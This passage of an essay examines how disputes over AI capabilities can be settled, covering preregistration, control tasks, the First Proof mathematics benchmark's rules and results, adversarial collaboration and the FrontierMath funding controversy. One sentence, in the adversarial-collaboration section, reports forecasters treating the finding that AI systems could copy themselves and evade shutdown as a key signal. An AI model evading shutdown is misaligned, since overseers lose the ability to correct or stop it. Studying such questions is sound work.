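The evidence from other fields is encouraging, though none of it comes from a controlled experiment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large US government-funded trials of heart treatments published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Registration may not explain all of either difference, because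 heart treatment had already improved by 2000, which left less to gain, and psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. But the gap between 96% and 44% is what we would expect if registration stopped researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results.

Researchers often depart from the plans they register. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared 27 registered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans. Only two had no deviations, one disclosed all of them, and nine disclosed none. Registration evidently does little unless somebody compares the plan with the final report. Most journal readers never will, but the losing side in a dispute has a strong reason to.

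Deviations aren't necessarily a problem if readers can see them. Thomas and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that the seven configurations in their own trial came from GPT-5.4, which wasn't on the registered list of pilot models because OpenAI had released it only shortly before. With GPT-5.3, the latest model on the list, five configurations would have qualified and all five would have failed on Grok, so the change doesn't affect the conclusion.

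A dishonest researcher can run secret pilots and leave them out of the registration. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a public record makes the lie riskier. Using cases or models that don't exist yet gives better protection because it doesn't depend on honesty. As with hashes, the researcher could also register ten plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-identical submissions, and OSF makes every registration public after a set period. The risk is smaller when two opponents sign the same registration, because hiding other plans would require both to cheat.

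Researchers don't have to register anything before playing with a model. Some worry that registration will discourage this kind of exploration, which has revealed many surprising facts about language models. But someone who discovers that a model can do something new can post it that day as an exploratory finding, then register a proper test of it the next day. If the test succeeds, the finding will be much more convincing.

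The objection that models change too fast is stronger for journals, where reviewing a plan can take months, than for a dispute between two people. The meeting test takes nine days from registration to publication, mostly for reading answers. If Anthropic released a new model on the second day, the result would still be about Fable 5.2, and the same registration could be reused for the new model by changing the model name and seed.

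## Running a test that both sides accept

Two opponents can register a test, run it exactly as planned and still disagree, because the loser may conclude from the result that the test was bad. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using a dispute among physicists about gravitational waves.

In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves with heavy aluminium bars designed to vibrate when a wave passed through. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either their detectors were too poor to pick up the waves, or there were no waves to detect and something was wrong with Weber's. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether there were waves to detect, but they couldn't tell which detectors were good until they knew the answer. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the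 experimenter's regress.

People who argue about AI often judge a test by whether its result fits what they already believe. When a model passes, a sceptic who is sure that language models can't reason suspects that the test questions were in its training data. When a model fails, an enthusiast suspects that the prompt was bad. If the result is their only evidence about the quality of the test, no test can change either person's mind.

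### Control tasks

To break the circle, people have to judge the test on cases whose outcome they already know. Weber's critics sent small electrical pulses into the detectors and found that his system detected the pulses less well than their own did. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins concluded that this kind of check can't end a dispute by itself, because both sides first have to agree that the known case is similar enough to the disputed one.

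The philosopher Allan Franklin thought Collins made the physicists' verdict look more arbitrary than it was. The critics had also tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data and found nothing. Weber had reported that his detector and one in Rochester responded at the same moments, but the two recordings used different time zones and the matching signals were about four hours apart, which showed that his method could find matches between unrelated signals.

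The pulses were a positive control, a case in which a sound test should give a positive result. The mistimed recordings accidentally served as a negative control, where the result should be negative. In a dispute about an AI model, a positive control is a task that both sides know the model can do, run through the same harness and grader as the disputed task. Jo's keyword grader would have failed this check immediately. A negative control might be a well-written wrong answer mixed in with the real answers to see whether the grader accepts it.

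Suppose a believer is 90% confident that a model is capable, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the harness is broken, in which case every task fails. On a working harness, a capable model still fails 5% of the time. The chance that a capable model fails is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 43%, so a failure lowers the believer's confidence only to 79%. If the model first passes a few control tasks that it would have failed on a broken harness, that chance drops to 5%, and the same failure should lower the believer's confidence to 31%.

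Weber's objection applies here too. Passing ten short sums doesn't show that the harness leaves room for a 1,023-move solution. Each side should therefore propose some of the controls, and both should accept the whole set before anybody runs the disputed tasks.

Controls are more convincing when the people applying the test can't recognise them. In September 2010 a few members of LIGO, the project that later detected gravitational waves, secretly fed a fake signal into its detectors. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. This showed that the detectors and the analysis could find such a signal.

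### First Proof in February 2026

First Proof, a series of challenges in research mathematics, is the most thorough attempt so far to build an AI test that both sides will accept. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the research of eleven mathematicians. They had solved all ten, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but hadn't put the answers online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later, so nobody could suspect them of changing an answer after seeing what the models wrote.

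New questions were meant to rule out memorised answers, and they mostly did. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports two exceptions. A proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth problem already existed, and an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first problem, although the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

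Anybody could enter, with any system and any amount of help. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but didn't enforce this, and they had no formal grading scheme. They also warned that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. In their own tests, the best public models solved two problems. Amateurs and mathematicians who built harnesses around public models solved one more. OpenAI and Google, using internal systems, fully or partly solved as many as eight between them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

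The companies may have had better models, better harnesses or help from mathematicians. Google said there had been "absolutely no human intervention", but outsiders couldn't check this. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

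Even the number of correct proofs was uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI gave up on its proof of Problem 2, which lowered the count to five. *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, by Moskowitz, gives the combined total for all systems as "at least six", not eight.

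The February batch changed some minds. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved, had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, and later said that the overall performance was better than that. But the batch didn't settle much, because nobody could tell how much of the performance was due to the AI.

### What the organisers changed

For the next batch, the organisers took control of the test, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Entrants had to submit code that called publicly available models, accepted all ten problems at once and returned its answers within 24 hours. The organisers ran the code on their own cloud account and could publish everything it produced. OpenAI and three university teams agreed to these terms.

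Thirty experts then met at Harvard for two days to referee the answers. They saw each solution under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger. Two or three experts rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Referees treated a mathematical error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the fix.

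The October batch kept most of this but changed the scoring. Referees now gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, on a scale from −1 to 1. A system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero on it, which was better than submitting a bad proof.

| Complaint about an earlier batch | Rule that answered it | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians may have helped the model | The organisers run every system, with no human input | June |
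| The team may have picked the best of several attempts | One submission per problem | June |
| Nobody else can use the winning system | Public models only, with the code of any harness published | June |
| Nobody knows which proofs are correct | Experts grade them without knowing which system wrote them | June |
| A proof can pass while copying a paper without credit | Attribution has its own score | October |
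| Confident wrong proofs waste experts' time | A wrong proof can score below zero | October |

The rules also weaken the common objection that a model failed because a hostile tester prompted it badly, since each entrant chose how to question its own models. OpenAI, for example, wrote the prompt that the organisers used with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems.

Contributors had to write down beforehand what was new about their proofs and how hard they thought the problems were. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted Problem 2 from his own theorem about paper Möbius bands. He predicted that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his argument. Two of them didn't cite his paper,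 and one of those two copied parts of it almost line by line.

Because Schwartz had written this before the test, nobody could accuse him of belittling the result afterwards. The three solutions still passed, since under the rules correct mathematics couldn't fail because of bad citations. That rule was reasonable for testing whether AI can produce a valid proof, but readers interested in originality needed the referees' comments as well as the score.

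### Did the best system solve six or seven?

The organisers published the June results on June 10. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and could consult other models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gave its score as six out of ten, while *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave it as "six or seven".

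Officially, ProofCouncil solved six problems. It submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have received the top rating there, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so on its own and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other problem. Counting Problem 6 would bring ProofCouncil's total to seven, which is easy to confuse with the seven problems that at least one of the four systems solved.

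Howlett instead attributes the range to answers close to the line between minor and major revisions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the referees' individual votes in a table, and they don't support that explanation for ProofCouncil. The referees voted unanimously on each of its solutions, passing six and failing three. Across the whole batch of 39 solutions, referees disagreed about whether to pass only one, the UCLA team's answer to Problem 7, which passed.

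If anything, someone could argue for five because of Problem 3. It asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and ProofCouncil answered for only some of them. But the contributors' own solution was also incomplete, and all three referees accepted ProofCouncil's solution as correct and new.

The missing answer also exposes a gap in the rules on retries. According to a footnote in the official report, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil might have had seven passes with a retry, and OpenAI might have had four instead of five without one. A fairer rule would give every entrant the same number of retries after a server error and none after a bad answer. The best description of ProofCouncil's existing result is "six passes in nine submissions, with one technical failure".

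The weakest entrant, Princeton's harness Momus, also had technical trouble. It solved one problem, and its team reported that at least four calls to the model showed signs of a timing fault. The score fairly measures how the harness performed that day, but it is poor evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside it. An easy control problem at the start of each run might have revealed the fault.

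### The October results

First Proof (2026) announced the next results on October 14. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

| Batch | System | Main model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
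| June | OpenAI, no harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| October | OpenAI, no harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That is evidence against the view that open models are only about four months behind, at least for research mathematics. However, the result comes from one model in one harness, and another harness might have done better or worse. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to see how they fail.

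Siege, which Anthropic supplied, withheld answers to five problems and was right on three of the other five. Withholding an answer had no benefit under the June rules. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that the new scoring takes into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof. A mathematician who has to read every submission might prefer Siege to a system that solved four problems and submitted six bad proofs, so the number of problems solved is no longer enough to compare systems.

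The separate scores also show that a correct proof can be poorly cited or poorly explained. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition.

The run with Astra alone cost $36, or about $5 per solved problem. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and solved two more problems, so each additional solution cost more than $900. Whether "AI can solve nine in ten of these problems" is true therefore depends on the budget.

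### What people can still dispute

Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A score of six out of ten is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 26% to 88% on problems of the same kind by the exact binomial method, or from 31% to 83% by Wilson's formula. If ProofCouncil had been equally good in both batches, and the problems equally hard, a gap as large as the one between six and nine would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

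The two October leaders are also close. They differed on either two or four problems, depending on whether Astra solved the one ProofCouncil missed. Coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as theirs at least half the time. The gap between Astra and Humanize is harder to explain by chance, because Astra won on all seven problems where they differed. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all seven less than 2% of the time.

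One batch of problems may also be harder than another, and the time mathematicians spent on them isn't a reliable guide to their difficulty. Problem 6 in June took its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4 took about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress on it. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The organisers could have run ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the October problems as a control. If it had solved five again, the improvement would have been easier to credit to the new models.

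Before June, contributors tried their candidate problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and dropped two because the answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the remaining ten. The June scores therefore measure performance on problems that public models had already failed to solve in a quick attempt, and AI might do better on a random sample of lemmas that mathematicians are working on.

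Castelvecchi's headline, "Humans outperform AI", needs a similar qualification. Humans had already solved every problem in the test, so they were bound to score 100%. A fair contest would give other mathematicians the same ten problems and 24 hours to solve them, and few of them could handle such a range of fields. The headline is right that the AI systems failed to match the experts who found the proofs, some of whom had worked for months.

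First Proof also turned down offers to test unreleased models. That keeps the results useful to mathematicians, who can't use those models, but makes a low score weak evidence about the best systems inside the companies. Google's Aletheia, one of the strongest entrants in February, couldn't take part in June. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal benchmarks, would have liked to see such models tested "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". An organiser could run an unreleased model under the June rules and list the result separately, provided the company gave up control of the run.

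A sceptic might also object to the funding. Nobody funded the February batch, but First Proof has since accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have entered systems. The donations helped to pay for problems and refereeing, and none of the money went to the editors or directors. Contributors to the June batch promised not to work for AI companies from March to September. Blind grading makes it hard to favour a donor, and anyone who suspects it can read the published proofs, referee reports and logs. A donor could still influence which kinds of problems or systems the organisers choose, so a sceptic should check those choices first.

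The referees are the hardest part of the test for outsiders to check. Their near-unanimous votes are reassuring, but the referees met in one place and could ask each other for clarification, so the votes weren't fully independent. They also knew that all 39 solutions in June came from AI systems. Adding a few human proofs and a few proofs with planted errors, under the same animal names, would have shown how often referees rejected good work or passed bad work. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided referees by accepting only proofs that Lean could check, which makes the task harder in a different way.

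Grading by another model is still not an adequate substitute. In September, Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had built the UCLA entry, ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems and recorded ten passes out of ten. AI graders made the decisions, and one of the passes was for a partial answer. The answers had been public for three months, although the researchers turned off web search. They also let two problems run well past the original time limit.

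Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these differences, and one of their experiments shows why the differences matter. The AI agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them and rejected 3 of 831. A separate AI reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted arguments and rejected 20. The sample wasn't random, so this rejection rate of roughly 10% isn't an estimate of the overall error rate, but it is a good reason not to let a system review its own work.

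### Opponents who design one study together

First Proof puts a third party in charge. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents instead design one study together, usually with a neutral person's help, and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea because he was tired of exchanges in which each side only defended itself.

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez ran an early test of this kind. Latham had found that people perform as well when a manager assigns them a goal as when they help to set it, but Erez had found that assigned goals worked much less well. In 1988 they published four experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke, a colleague they both trusted, as mediator. Much of the difference between their results came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's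 had curtly told people what to do.

Both psychologists signed the paper that reported this, so they changed their minds about why their results differed. Neither had to disown the earlier data, just as two conflicting screenshots of the same chatbot can both be genuine. To find the cause, they had to test both sets of instructions in one experiment.

A more recent attempt, this one about AI, was less successful. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at about 20% and the sceptical group at about 0.1%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

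They had more success in finding events before 2030 that ought to change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown, but even that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The participants disagreed about what would happen over many decades, and they had no experiment that could test most of it. Latham and Erez, like most people who argue about a current model's abilities, disagreed about something they could measure within months.

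The method needs two opponents who are willing to work together and to publish a result they dislike. It suits a dispute in which both sides have tested carefully and got different answers, and is less useful against someone who only wants to post a screenshot. The mediator matters too, because the two sides will disagree about small choices that neither foresaw, and someone has to make those choices without knowing which side they help.

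### Private test sets and who pays for them

First Proof can use each problem only once, because it publishes everything afterwards. A third party can instead keep a set of questions private and test new models on it for years. That makes scores easier to compare over time and keeps the answers out of training data, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, is the best-known example. It contained several hundred difficult mathematics problems, almost all private, with answers that a program could check. That December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. At the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known it was involved.

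Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted it should have insisted on more openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding back some problems the company hadn't seen. There was no evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement. But a sceptic could now explain the 25% by saying that the company had seen the answers, and outsiders couldn't rule that out.

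Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April and got about 10%. That didn't settle the argument either, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and a different selection of problems. Epoch changed its mind about disclosure, but the dispute over the original score ended unresolved because outsiders never got access to the version that produced it.

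Keeping problems private also hides ordinary mistakes. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. Outsiders could hardly have found these errors, since Epoch had published only a dozen examples. With First Proof, any mathematician can read the problems, the official solutions and the referees' reasons, and challenge them.

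A person who holds a private test set for two opponents can avoid most of this trouble. They should say who is paying for the test before anybody writes a question, tell contributors who will see their work, and withhold some questions from every company with a model in the test. Comparing a model's scores on the seen and unseen questions then gives some evidence about whether access helped. The unseen set has to be large enough to show a difference. With 50 questions, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points, so a modest advantage from having seen the other questions would be too small to detect.

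Sending questions to a closed model also shows them to the company that runs it. In February, First Proof's organisers turned off the option that let companies train on their chats, but OpenAI could still keep the questions for 30 days and Google for three days. For the preliminary tests before June, they used a service under which the model providers promised to keep nothing. A third party without such an agreement should treat a question as private only until its first use, and write new ones for the next test.
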